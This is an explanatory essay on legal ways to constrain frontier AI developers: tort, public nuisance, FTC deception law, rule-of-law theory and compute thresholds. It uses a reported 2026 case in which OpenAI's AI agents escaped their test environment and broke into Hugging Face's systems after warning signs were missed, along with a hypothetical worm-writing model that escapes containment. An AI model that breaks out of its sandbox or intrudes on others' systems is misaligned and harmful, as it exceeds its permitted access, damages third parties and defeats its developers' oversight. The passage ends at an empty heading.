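# Enforcing legal constraints on frontier AI developers: ordinary courts and specialised regimes

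## Courts, regulators and the parts of an enforceable rule

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Legislators, state lawyers and private claimants are trying to constrain them, partly with long-standing laws that apply to every business and partly with rules written only for this industry. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step) escaped the environment in which OpenAI was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own.

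Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, so a prosecutor might have taken up the case. But crimes of unauthorised access usually depend on what the accused intended, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. Hugging Face could sue for its own losses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, could investigate whether OpenAI had misled its customers about safety. California's attorney general went to court in November, under law that applies to any business. All of these parties act after the event, and OpenAI had needed no official's permission to run the test.

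### A promise and a legal constraint

A legal constraint is a duty that someone outside the company can enforce against the company's wishes. A promise may have the same content but not be enforceable in this way. One such promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document signed on 29 September 2026 by President Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

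Each company agreed to run "robust internal controls" on its models during training and deployment, in part to keep the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an independent outside auditor or evaluator would check that the controls worked. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and ensure that the company fixed any problems they identified. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes the text at length, describes the Accord as mandating these steps, and Trump called it "morally binding". But it has no legal force, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* makes clear. It also applies only to companies that signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

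In the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, credits the Accord with leaving companies room to innovate, including on safety. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, says that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. The companies were already taking some of the Accord's steps or had previously promised them, so it is hard to credit the Accord with much that is new.

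Officials and signatories met again on 3 December and set dates for the promises. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. It also reports that the companies "will aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same January date. The dates make the promises easier to check, but they do not entitle anyone to take a company to court for missing one.

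A public promise can also have legal consequences if it is deceptive. When the White House collected an earlier set of voluntary AI commitments in 2023, a law firm's commentary, *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren’t just voluntary*, pointed out that the FTC can act against companies over the promises they make to consumers, whether in a privacy policy or in terms of service. If a company announces that an outside auditor checks its models and no auditor does, the FTC may have a case about the announcement. It would not have a case about the missing audit if the company had never mentioned one. A company can limit its exposure by promising less or more vaguely.

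### What a rule needs before anyone can enforce it

An enforceable rule has four parts: a standard definite enough to apply, someone entitled to act on a breach, evidence they can obtain, and a remedy that changes conduct. A company reluctant to comply can ignore a rule that lacks any of these, though the rule may still influence a well-meaning company.

The standard need not be a number. Negligence law makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take "reasonable care", a phrase about as vague as "robust internal controls". The standard is workable because a judge or jury decides what reasonable care required in each case, and the decision binds the parties. Under the Accord, the companies themselves will meet to work out standards, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Two auditors could examine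 the same controls and reach opposite conclusions without either departing from the text.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how the two sides would argue over reasonable care. According to OpenAI's own technical report, as covered in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs before the attack that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. That counts towards fault, since a careful company acts on warnings. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded to the California suit by saying that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. If so, that is some evidence of what careful developers can manage, although an entire industry can be careless.

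Someone must also be entitled to enforce the rule. In a negligence claim, that is normally the person who suffered the harm. Where a statute creates the duty, the legislature may leave enforcement to officials, or it may also grant a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a breach. The choice matters most when the harm is spread over many people, none of whom has lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Public nuisance law has long addressed this problem by letting the state sue on everyone's behalf over an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as safety. Trump spoke of naming an overseer and a committee of about ten people for the Accord, but the document gives them no power to sue a company that does not comply.

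Evidence is probably the hardest part to secure with frontier AI, because the records of what a model did in testing are on the developer's own computers. In August, OpenAI published a 37-page account of the July events, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day. That is a lot of disclosure by the standards of most industries. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the two organisations for the analysis and limited it to 7 to 13 July. The public therefore learned about the earlier warning signs from OpenAI itself.

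An investigator with legal powers, by contrast, can issue a subpoena, a compulsory demand for information, but may still not get full answers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI during his inquiry. His office maintains that OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered and that the full scope of the problem is therefore unknown, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that it had been transparent and had engaged constructively with the office. The best-known figure in the dispute, more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, comes from the company's own reporting. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* rightly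 warns against reading it as 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

An enforceable rule also includes a remedy. Damages are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay to those it has harmed. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a company that disobeys faces punishment. A civil penalty is a sum that a lawbreaker pays to the state without a criminal conviction. A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, so an authority can stop the activity by refusing or revoking the licence.

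A legal remedy works only if the penalty or order matters more to the company than what it gains by carrying on. The California suit seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. For a company of OpenAI's size, that would be negligible if the court counted a handful of violations but serious if it counted hundreds of thousands. An injunction does not depend on the size of a penalty, but the judge has to describe the required conduct precisely enough that the company, and later the court, can tell whether the company has complied.

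### Ordinary courts, general law and specialised regimes

Ordinary courts hear all kinds of cases, from broken contracts and road accidents to claims against AI companies. General law binds everyone alike and includes negligence, nuisance, fraud and consumer protection. Bonta appealed to it when he wrote that AI developers bear responsibility "like any business" (quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He relies on public nuisance and on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a statute that lets courts stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices in any trade. Many states have similarly broad statutes, which lawyers call "Little FTC Acts", and IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that Congress designed the federal FTC Act to leave room for them.

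A specialised regime consists of rules for one activity and a regulator, tribunal or procedure created to apply them. For example, a drug manufacturer must satisfy an expert agency before it sells a new drug, and the agency keeps monitoring the drug afterwards. Supervision is this continuing oversight, in which officials may demand information and use discretion in acting on it.

Legislatures freely combine general or special law with enforcement through courts or regulators. A statute may impose duties on frontier AI developers alone and leave the attorney general to enforce them in the ordinary courts. The FTC is a regulator, but the ban on deceptive practices that it enforces covers sellers of mattresses as well as sellers of AI. A company that loses before a regulator can usually ask a court for judicial review, an examination of whether the official decision was lawful. The reviewing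 court considers whether the agency stayed within its powers, followed the required procedure and had adequate grounds, but it does not normally decide afresh whether a drug or an AI model is safe.

Whether a rule applies to everyone or only to AI developers is a separate question from whether an ordinary court or a specialised body applies it first, and it helps to ask both about any proposal. A rule for a single industry must also be consistent with equality before the law and with the principle that laws should be general, but singling out an industry does not by itself violate either.

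### Acting before harm and acting after it

Courts award damages only after harm has occurred, but the prospect of paying them may still prevent harm by giving a company a reason to take care. That reason weakens if the company doubts that anyone will trace the harm to it, or if the possible harm exceeds the value of everything it owns. A licence requires the developer to satisfy an official before it begins the licensed activity, so the official must judge a danger that has not yet appeared.

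Much enforcement falls between these two. If a developer breaches a duty to report incidents or to admit an auditor, a court can penalise the breach before anyone is hurt. Courts can also grant injunctions, not only to end a wrong in progress but also to prevent a threatened one, provided the claimant can show that the threat is real.

In the weeks before the break-in, the warning signs at OpenAI were a reason to stop the tests for anyone who saw them and had the authority to act, but by November they had become evidence of fault. An official acting early needs access to the company while events are unfolding. A court acting later can work from records, provided the company has kept them and the court can compel it to hand them over.

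### The proposed constraints

Proposed constraints on frontier AI developers range from the existing duties of every business to outright prohibitions. A single law may combine several.

- Pay for harm. The developer compensates people whom its models injure, either only where it was careless or under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness.

- Make no false safety claims. This covers what a developer tells customers, investors and the public about how it tests and guards its models.

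- Publish a safety framework and follow it. A safety framework is a document in which the developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Publishing and following are separate duties, and an outsider can check the first far more easily.

- Report incidents. The rule has to define an incident. An agent that escapes its test environment and touches nobody else's systems may or may not count, and such escapes are the early warnings that an official would most want to hear about.

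- Accept audits. Outside examiners assess the developer's models and safeguards. Much depends on who picks the auditor and who decides which weeks and which systems the auditor may look at.

- Obtain approval before training or before release. These are very different rules. At the time of the July incident OpenAI was testing two models, one of which it had not released to the public, so a rule about release alone would not have reached the testing of that model.

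- Stay under a limit on compute or capability. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. A capability limit depends on what the finished model can do, which somebody has to find out by testing it.

- Do not build self-improving systems, meaning AI that designs and trains its own successors with little or no human involvement. Programmers already use AI to write ordinary software, so a ban has to say at what point assistance to human researchers turns into the thing it forbids.

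## Equality before the law and general rules

A duty to publish a safety framework or stay under a compute limit would apply to only a handful of companies. Some people will see that as a departure from the rule of law, the ideal that settled laws, rather than the wishes of whoever holds power, should determine what the state may do to people. The phrase is easy to abuse. Tom Bingham's 2006 lecture *The Rule of Law*, given while he was Britain's senior law lord, cites several scholars' complaints that the phrase often expresses little more than approval, and notes that both sides invoked it in *Bush v. Gore*, the case that settled the 2000 US presidential election. But two principles of the rule of law are definite enough to test a law against. Equality before the law means that the same law applies to everyone unless a relevant difference justifies another rule. Generality means that a law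 should describe kinds of conduct rather than name persons.

### One law in the ordinary courts

The best-known account of legal equality comes from the English jurist A. V. Dicey, in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885). By the rule of law Dicey meant, among other things, that the state could punish people or take their property only for a distinct breach of law established in an ordinary court. He contrasted this with governments whose officials had wide discretion to arrest or expel people. He also meant that everyone, whatever their rank, answered to the ordinary law in the ordinary courts, so a Prime Minister or a constable who acted without legal authority was as liable as any other citizen.

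Dicey accepted that some people had extra legal duties. Soldiers and clergymen of the Established Church had obligations that other citizens did not, and special tribunals heard some of the cases against them. He thought this was consistent with equality before the law because they generally kept the duties of ordinary citizens as well. By the same reasoning, a law could require frontier AI developers to report incidents, as long as they remained liable for negligence like everyone else. Dicey's principle would count against a regime in which official approval protected a developer from lawsuits.

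Later lawyers doubted that England had ever worked as Dicey described. William Robson, in *Justice and Administrative Law* (1928), documented how often Parliament had given ministers and special tribunals power to decide disputes. Ivor Jennings, in *The Law and the Constitution* (1933), argued that Dicey had overlooked the broad discretionary powers of public authorities, and that equality before the law could only mean treating like cases alike. Pawnbrokers, for example, had been subject to their own statutes long before Dicey wrote. Yet his doctrine still had such authority half a century after Dicey's book appeared that a special inquiry, the Donoughmore Committee, examined whether recent constitutional changes had infringed it, as Roger Michener (1982) recounts in *Dicey*.

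Dicey's picture of continental Europe was also unreliable. The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that Germany's administrative courts, which hear disputes between citizens and officials, were independent judicial bodies from the start. The Italian jurist Bruno Leoni, in *Leoni on the Rule of Law*, traces almost all the features that Dicey admired to continental constitutions. Hayek thought Dicey's mistake had done harm because it led British lawyers to regard any separate administrative court as a denial of the rule of law, while officials' powers grew without a suitable body to control them.

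### General rules, announced in advance

Hayek cared more about the form of a law than about which court applies it. In *The Road to Serfdom* he described the ideal as government under rules "fixed and announced beforehand". He developed the idea in *The Constitution of Liberty*, where a proper law applies to unknown people whenever certain conditions arise, and mentions no particular person, place or object. Legislators who cannot tell whom a law will affect cannot use it against an enemy, and they are unlikely to make it oppressive if they must live under it too. A company can read such a law, predict what the state will do and plan accordingly.

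Hayek still accepted laws for particular classes of people, and he admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory test of which classes are legitimate. A class can be worded to fit one known party. His example is the German customs tariff of 1902, which set a special duty on brown or dappled cows that were reared at least 300 metres above sea level and spent a month each summer above 800 metres. The tariff named no country, but it let Germany give a special rate to Alpine cattle without offering it to every trading partner entitled to equal treatment.

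When a law singles out a class of people, Hayek suggested asking whether most people both inside and outside the class support the distinction. If only those inside favour it, it is a privilege, and if only those outside do, it is discrimination. This test is hard to apply because an established AI developer, for example, might welcome an expensive audit rule that keeps new competitors out, so its support would prove little about whether the rule is fair to those competitors. Hayek also asked whether legislators could foresee how the law would affect particular people, because he considered predictably helping or harming known people incompatible with equality.

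In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described an imaginary king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways, and derived eight requirements from these failures. There must be general rules, and the state must publish them, make them clear and avoid making them retroactive. The rules must not contradict one another, demand the impossible or change too often, and officials must follow them. By generality Fuller meant only that there must be rules of some kind. He gave the example of American regulatory agencies that failed this requirement by deciding case after case without developing rules. He treated whether laws should avoid naming particular people as a separate question of fairness.

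Joseph Raz separated the rule of law from justice. In "The Rule of Law and Its Virtue" (1977), he argued that law must be able to guide people's behaviour, which requires it to be open, clear, reasonably stable and prospective. An unjust law can meet that standard. Raz also accepted orders addressed to one person, such as a police officer's directions to a driver or a licence with conditions for a single applicant, as long as officials issue them under general and stable rules. On his account, a rule for frontier AI developers might be unfair but still consistent with the rule of law.

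Bingham restored equality as a requirement of the rule of law. One of the eight "sub-rules" in his lecture, which he later expanded into a book of the same title, is that the law should apply equally to all except where objective differences justify differentiation. He accepted special provision for children, prisoners and people with mental illness, but rejected a special law for people with red hair. The difference must also be relevant to the particular rule. The law may treat a foreign national with no right to live in Britain differently over removal from the country, but not over unrelated matters. Similarly, a company whose models can break into other people's computers differs from a bakery in a way that justifies special duties on security testing, but not a special rule on holiday pay.

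### The rule, the enforcer and the official's discretion

Objections to a special regime for AI often conflate three questions: whether the rule applies only to one class, whether a body other than an ordinary court enforces it, and how much discretion officials have. The answer to one does not determine the others. The FTC, for instance, is a specialised agency, but it enforces a rule that covers every trade. A statute that requires only frontier AI developers to publish a document leaves officials hardly any discretion over whether a company has published it. A prosecutor who applies the general criminal law in ordinary courts, by contrast, has a great deal of discretion over whom to charge.

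A special enforcer can be consistent with the rule of law if it acts much as a court would. The legal historian William Holdsworth, whom Hayek quotes, held that officials outside the courts can exercise discretion without violating the rule of law if that discretion is judicial in kind, but not if it is purely administrative. In 1957 a British committee chaired by Oliver Franks described tribunals as machinery for adjudication rather than parts of a ministry, and concluded that they should be open, fair and impartial. Openness meant public hearings and reasons for decisions. Fairness meant a clear procedure in which people knew the case against them and could answer it, and impartiality meant freedom from the influence of the government department concerned.

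The Franks committee recognised that tribunals could be cheaper, quicker and more expert than courts, but still preferred a court unless there was a special reason for a tribunal. Expertise would be the obvious reason for an AI tribunal, but such a tribunal might struggle to be open and impartial. Evidence of how a model defeats its safeguards could be dangerous to publish, and many of the people able to judge that evidence will have worked for the developer or a competitor.

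In the United States, the argument is about agencies that make rules, investigate breaches and decide cases. In *Is Administrative Law Unlawful?* (2014), Philip Hamburger argues that only the legislature and the courts may bind people, and that an agency that does so revives the power English kings once claimed to act outside the law. In his view, good procedure would not solve the problem, because the agency should not have this power at all. In *Law and Leviathan* (2020), Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule use Fuller's requirements to defend agencies. American courts already expect agencies to follow their own rules, explain changes of policy and avoid most retroactive rule-making, and Sunstein and Vermeule argue that these demands bring agencies closer to the rule of law.

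The two books disagree partly because Hamburger asks who may bind people, while Sunstein and Vermeule mainly ask how an agency should use its power. Someone who accepts Hamburger's premise will object even to a well-run AI regulator, but that premise gives them no reason to object to a special duty that Congress writes into a statute and an ordinary court enforces.

Wide discretion is harder to defend. Bingham thought that the law should define an official's discretion narrowly and that the official should be able to give reasons for each use of it. Hayek set a stricter test, under which an independent court must be able to decide both whether the official had authority to make a decision and whether the law called for the one made. He accepted that officials may destroy a farmer's cattle to stop a contagious disease, because an impartial court can judge whether this was necessary for the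 purpose of the law. It is less clear that a court could judge a refusal to license an AI model as too dangerous, because experts have no settled measure of how dangerous a model is.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that regulators begin with broad principles, such as requiring frontier AI systems to be safe and secure, and closely oversee how developers comply. They think regulators should probably move towards specific rules over time. They accept that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce. But such rules can quickly become outdated or encourage box-ticking, and many safety practices are still new.

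This approach gives officials the most discretion in the early years, when they know least. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are nonetheless better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier AI developers can handle the uncertainty. Large companies can probably afford the lawyers, but money does not protect a developer from an official who treats it more harshly than a competitor. If officials publish reasons for each decision, the next developer can at least insist on the same treatment.

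### A law for a handful of companies

If every legislator who votes for a law on frontier AI developers could list the companies it will bind, the law fails Hayek's test of foreseeability even if it names none of them. It also lacks the usual protection of a general law, which is that legislators and their voters would suffer under it if it were oppressive. They can raise the burden on a few companies with little effect on themselves, and they can adjust the definition to include a company they dislike or spare one they favour. A business that creates the same danger by other means escapes the law. If the aim is to make people take care with dangerous technology, a duty of care that covers everyone would achieve it without singling out particular companies.

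The case for a law that covers only a few frontier developers is that it applies to companies because of what they do. Any company can enter the class by training a sufficiently powerful model and leave it by stopping. Hayek accepted regulations that bind everybody who engages in a certain activity. He thought a legislature could ban phosphorus matches for health reasons, or allow them only with precautions, and that the ban should be judged by comparing its costs with its benefits. He did not consider how many people made matches. Some dangerous activities are so expensive that few companies undertake them. The legislators who wrote the first rules for nuclear power stations, for example, could also have named the likely operators. If that were enough to rule out a law, the state would be least able to regulate the activities that only the largest organisations can afford.

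A duty that covers everyone would not necessarily be more equal. Jennings's principle of treating like cases alike allows the law to treat different cases differently. A requirement to test for dangerous capabilities before releasing software would be pointless for a company that sells accounting packages. If legislators weakened the duty until every software company could bear it, it would do little to constrain the companies that caused the concern.

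The argument from activity and risk is the better one, at least against the complaint that the class of regulated companies is small. The fairness of any particular boundary still depends on how closely it follows the risk, and on whether a company outside the class would in practice come under the law if it began the same activity.

### Testing a threshold on three companies

A rule might apply to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has more than $500 million in annual revenue, two figures that also appear in California's frontier AI statute. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without interruption, would take about 116 days to reach 10^26. Compute is an easily measured proxy for what the model can do, and revenue is a proxy for the company's ability to bear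 the cost of compliance, so neither figure measures danger directly.

Now suppose that three invented companies have built models that are equally good at breaking into other people's computers.

| Company | Training operations | Annual revenue | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Alder | 3 × 10^26 | $4 billion | Yes |
| Birch | 3 × 10^26 | $40 million | No, because of revenue |
| Cedar | 5 × 10^25 | $8 billion | No, because of compute |

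Birch is a young company that has spent its investors' money on training and has few customers, but that does not make its model any safer. Under Bingham's test, Birch's small revenue is a good reason to excuse it from preparing a long annual report, but not to let it release a model that would be too dangerous for Alder to release. The rule does not cover Cedar because Cedar found a more efficient way to train. The rule may also apply to companies needlessly. It would cover, for example, a fourth company that used 3 × 10^26 operations and earned billions from a model that only forecast the weather.

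*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes rules as underinclusive when they miss conduct within their purpose and overinclusive when they cover conduct outside it. Some of both can be worth accepting. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour penalises some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers can follow it and police can enforce it more consistently than an instruction to drive safely. A compute threshold has the same advantage, since Alder can estimate before training whether the rule will apply. The unequal treatment of Alder and Cedar is therefore not enough to condemn the rule, but the rule becomes harder to defend if legislators learn that most dangerous models now resemble Cedar's and leave the threshold unchanged.

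Proxies do go out of date, and the article's most striking example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wrote it expecting digital audio tape recorders to become common in American homes. The Act made buyers of digital recording equipment pay royalties as part of the price, but its definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act didn't cover the device. The court noted that other manufacturers could also avoid the Act by passing the music through a computer.

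Over time, a compute threshold can miss capable models while covering unexceptional ones. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a company could reproduce Alder's model after three years with under 4 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. If chips become ten times faster over the same period, a thousand of them could perform 10^26 operations in the time it once took ten thousand. More companies would then cross the threshold, including some whose models no one still regarded as exceptional. Inflation would also gradually bring more companies over the revenue threshold.

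Companies can also exploit the wording of a definition, as states have done. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union got around this ban with a missile that left its orbital path before completing a full circuit, and so did not count as being in orbit. A developer might similarly stop training just below 10^26 operations and improve the model in ways the rule does not count.

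The article recommends using fewer proxies, stating the rule's purpose in its text, and reviewing and updating the rule often. Updating a threshold makes it more accurate but can conflict with Fuller's requirement that laws not change too often. It also gives whoever updates the threshold some control over which companies the rule covers. Hayek did not object in principle to an unelected authority making rules, provided it announced them before applying them and then followed them itself. An authority that reviews the threshold every January on published evidence meets that condition. If the authority lowered the threshold just after Cedar had criticised it, by exactly enough to cover Cedar, it would be using the threshold against the company.

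A rule that named Alder, by contrast, would bind Alder even after it had stopped training models, and would never bind Birch or Cedar, however dangerous their models became. Alder could not escape the rule by changing its conduct, though it might escape by moving its laboratory into a company with another name. Bingham gives an extreme example from the reign of Henry VIII. Parliament passed a statute convicting Richard Rose, the Bishop of Rochester's cook, of treason for poisoning the porridge, and ordered that he be boiled to death without a trial. This was a verdict on one man, although the statute also made a general rule, however cruel, by prescribing the same treatment for other poisoners. The US Constitution separately forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish named or easily identified people without trial.

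Legislators can also aim a law at Alder without naming it, by limiting the law to companies above the compute threshold that were founded in a certain year and have their headquarters in a certain city. One way to detect this is to ask what each condition contributes to the rule's purpose. The compute threshold contributes something, though imperfectly, while the founding date only helps to identify Alder, just as the colour of the cows helped to identify the Alpine cattle.

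### When a lawsuit singles out one company

The opposite worry is that general law can also be enforced against just one company. OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's suit appears to single it out over an industry-wide challenge. At least eight other states were already suing the company over its chatbot's effects on users.

Suing one company does not by itself make the law unequal. The same nuisance and consumer protection law applies to OpenAI's competitors, and the state would have to prove its case against any of them. A driver who breaks the speed limit can be fined even if others were speeding too. Selective enforcement is still a legitimate concern, because an attorney general chooses whom to sue and may do so for political reasons. OpenAI's complaint would be stronger if other developers had done much the same and the state had no good reason for leaving them alone.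 Showing that they share a technical problem would not be enough, because companies may respond to it differently and tell the public different things about it.

The objection that a court sets the standard after the act is harder to answer. Public nuisance depends on whether an interference was unreasonable, and neither "unreasonable" nor "unfair" specifies how securely a company must isolate a model during testing. If a judge finds OpenAI's precautions inadequate, the finding will apply to tests that the company ran before anyone had defined what was adequate. Under a statute with a threshold and a list of duties, OpenAI would have known more in advance about what it had to do.

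Applying an old standard to new facts differs from passing a new law against past conduct. OpenAI already knew that it had to avoid unreasonable interference with the public's safety, even if it did not know exactly what a court would require. Hayek insisted that laws must never be retrospective, but he thought a rule need not exist in words beforehand as long as people could predict what courts would decide. Bingham similarly quotes the European Court of Human Rights, which requires that people be able to foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, with legal advice if necessary.

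Bingham also thought judges could alter the law's direction by a few degrees but should not set it on a different course. Holding a company responsible when software under its control breaks into someone else's computers looks like a modest extension of existing law. It would be a larger step to declare the development of inadequately controlled AI a public nuisance, whether or not a particular model had yet harmed anyone. A careful lawyer could have warned OpenAI about liability for the break-in more confidently than about liability for public nuisance.

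The seriousness of the objection also depends on the remedy. An injunction mainly governs a company's future conduct, so it provides the notice that was missing before. Damages apply to past conduct, but without them the person harmed would bear the loss. Penalties are the most troubling because they punish. Bingham said that the need for clear law applies with "redoubled force" to crime, where judges may not create new offences. Civil penalties are not criminal convictions, but a company facing a large one has a similar reason to want clear warning.

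Defenders of the common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case, can reply that a decision against one company becomes a rule for all. Under the doctrine of precedent, lower courts must follow a higher court's ruling when similar facts arise. If an appeal court held in a case against OpenAI that a developer must stop a test once its agents have escaped, OpenAI's competitors and companies founded later would have to take the ruling into account. The rule would not name any company or need a compute threshold. It would also come from a real dispute in which both sides could present evidence about what developers can do.

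This reply is weaker in the early years of litigation. The first defendant pays to clarify the law for its competitors as well as itself, and the clarification may take years. California filed its case in the San Francisco Superior Court, a trial court whose decisions do not bind other courts. A precedent for the rest of the state would require an appeal and a published opinion, and courts elsewhere could still disagree with it. Many large cases also settle. A settlement here would bind OpenAI, but its competitors could only guess what a court would have required of them.

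## Damages after harm

A person injured by an AI model can already sue the developer under tort law, the part of general law that makes people compensate others for wrongful injury. American judges have developed most tort law case by case, and it differs from state to state, but negligence is the broadest claim in every state. The claimant has to show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

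### Duty, and other people's crimes

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to anyone they foreseeably put at risk, customer or not. Two years before the Hugging Face break-in, they imagined a model that writes a computer worm during testing, escapes through a weakness in the developer's containment and damages millions of machines. They thought existing law could make the developer pay for the damage.

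Duty is harder to establish when a person uses the model to commit a crime, because people generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's wrongdoing. One exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

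Suits over the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 raise a similar question about chatbots. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the claimants say that OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months before the attack. They allege that a safety team recommended telling the police, but that company leaders overruled it and only deactivated the account. The shooter then opened another.

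A company with a vast number of users doesn't know them as a therapist knows a patient. But the claimants' lawyer, Jay Edelson, also says that the chatbot helps plan murders, and someone who adds to a danger has a duty that a bystander lacks. OpenAI has contested this kind of claim in suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The outcome may therefore depend largely on what the chatbot wrote, because an answer that anyone could find in a library book is easier to defend than encouragement or tactical advice.

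### Breach and the Hand formula

To prove a breach, the claimant has to identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. The best-known test comes from Learned Hand, an American appeals judge, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. A person must take a precaution when its cost, B, is below the probability of the loss, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

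B < P × L

Suppose a more secure test environment would cost $50 million and reduce the chance of a $10 billion loss from 3% to 2%. The relevant P is the reduction of one percentage point. One per cent of $10 billion is $100 million, twice the cost of the precaution, so a developer that omits it is negligent. A second layer of security that cost another $50 million but reduced the chance by only a further 0.2 percentage points would prevent an average loss of $20 million, so the developer could reasonably omit it.

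The numbers are hard to find for AI. The first precaution breaks even at half a percentage point, and two honest experts could easily disagree by more than that about how often agents will escape. Car manufacturers have decades of accident records, but frontier AI developers have few such records. The downside of a precaution also includes more than the money spent on it, since a delay postpones whatever good the model would have done.

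Courts seldom do this calculation explicitly and often rely on simpler evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a developer that ignores industry safety standards gives the claimant strong evidence of negligence. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can be conclusive evidence if the statute was meant to prevent that sort of harm. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the eight suits described in a motion to bring the ChatGPT cases together in California include a negligence per se claim.

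Breach is harder to prove because even a developer often can't say why its model produced a particular output, whereas an engineer can examine a failed brake and find the crack. The claimant may know only that the model did something harmful. The developer also holds the test results, which the claimant can usually see only if the suit survives a motion to dismiss.

### Causation, and many contributors

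The claimant must next show that the harm would probably not have happened if the developer had taken care. A user set on violence might have found the same information elsewhere. In the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, OpenAI blames his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

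Another person's misuse can break the legal chain of causation if the developer could not have foreseen it. AI companies regularly publish warnings about misuse, which makes it harder for them to argue that it was unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, because the judges thought such liability would be bad for society. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who point this out, expect states to differ over AI as they have over guns.

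One company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third build it into an application, which a user then instructs. A court can hold several of them liable for the same injury, but the claimant must connect each one's carelessness to the harm. If a thief uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that a model was involved, let alone which one.

Courts have occasionally allowed claims from plaintiffs who could not show which defendant caused their injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed women injured by a drug their mothers had taken to claim damages from its manufacturers in proportion to market share. This was reasonable because the manufacturers had all used the same formula. Market-share liability would suit AI developers poorly, because their models differ in what they can do and in how well their safeguards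 work.

### Loss that negligence law leaves uncompensated

Negligence law readily compensates bodily injury and property damage, but is much less likely to compensate purely economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to the claimant's person or property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that lost income after a gas leak drove residents out of the neighbourhood. Judges fear that compensating everyone who indirectly loses money would leave no limit on liability.

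An AI agent that disabled a payment network for a day could leave thousands of shops in the same position as those businesses. Hugging Face has a better claim because the agents entered its own systems, although the parties might still dispute whether the money it spent on investigating was a purely economic loss. Other harms do not fall on any particular person. If AI-generated falsehoods distort an election, for example, no voter can show a personal injury that a court would know how to value.

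### Product liability and strict liability

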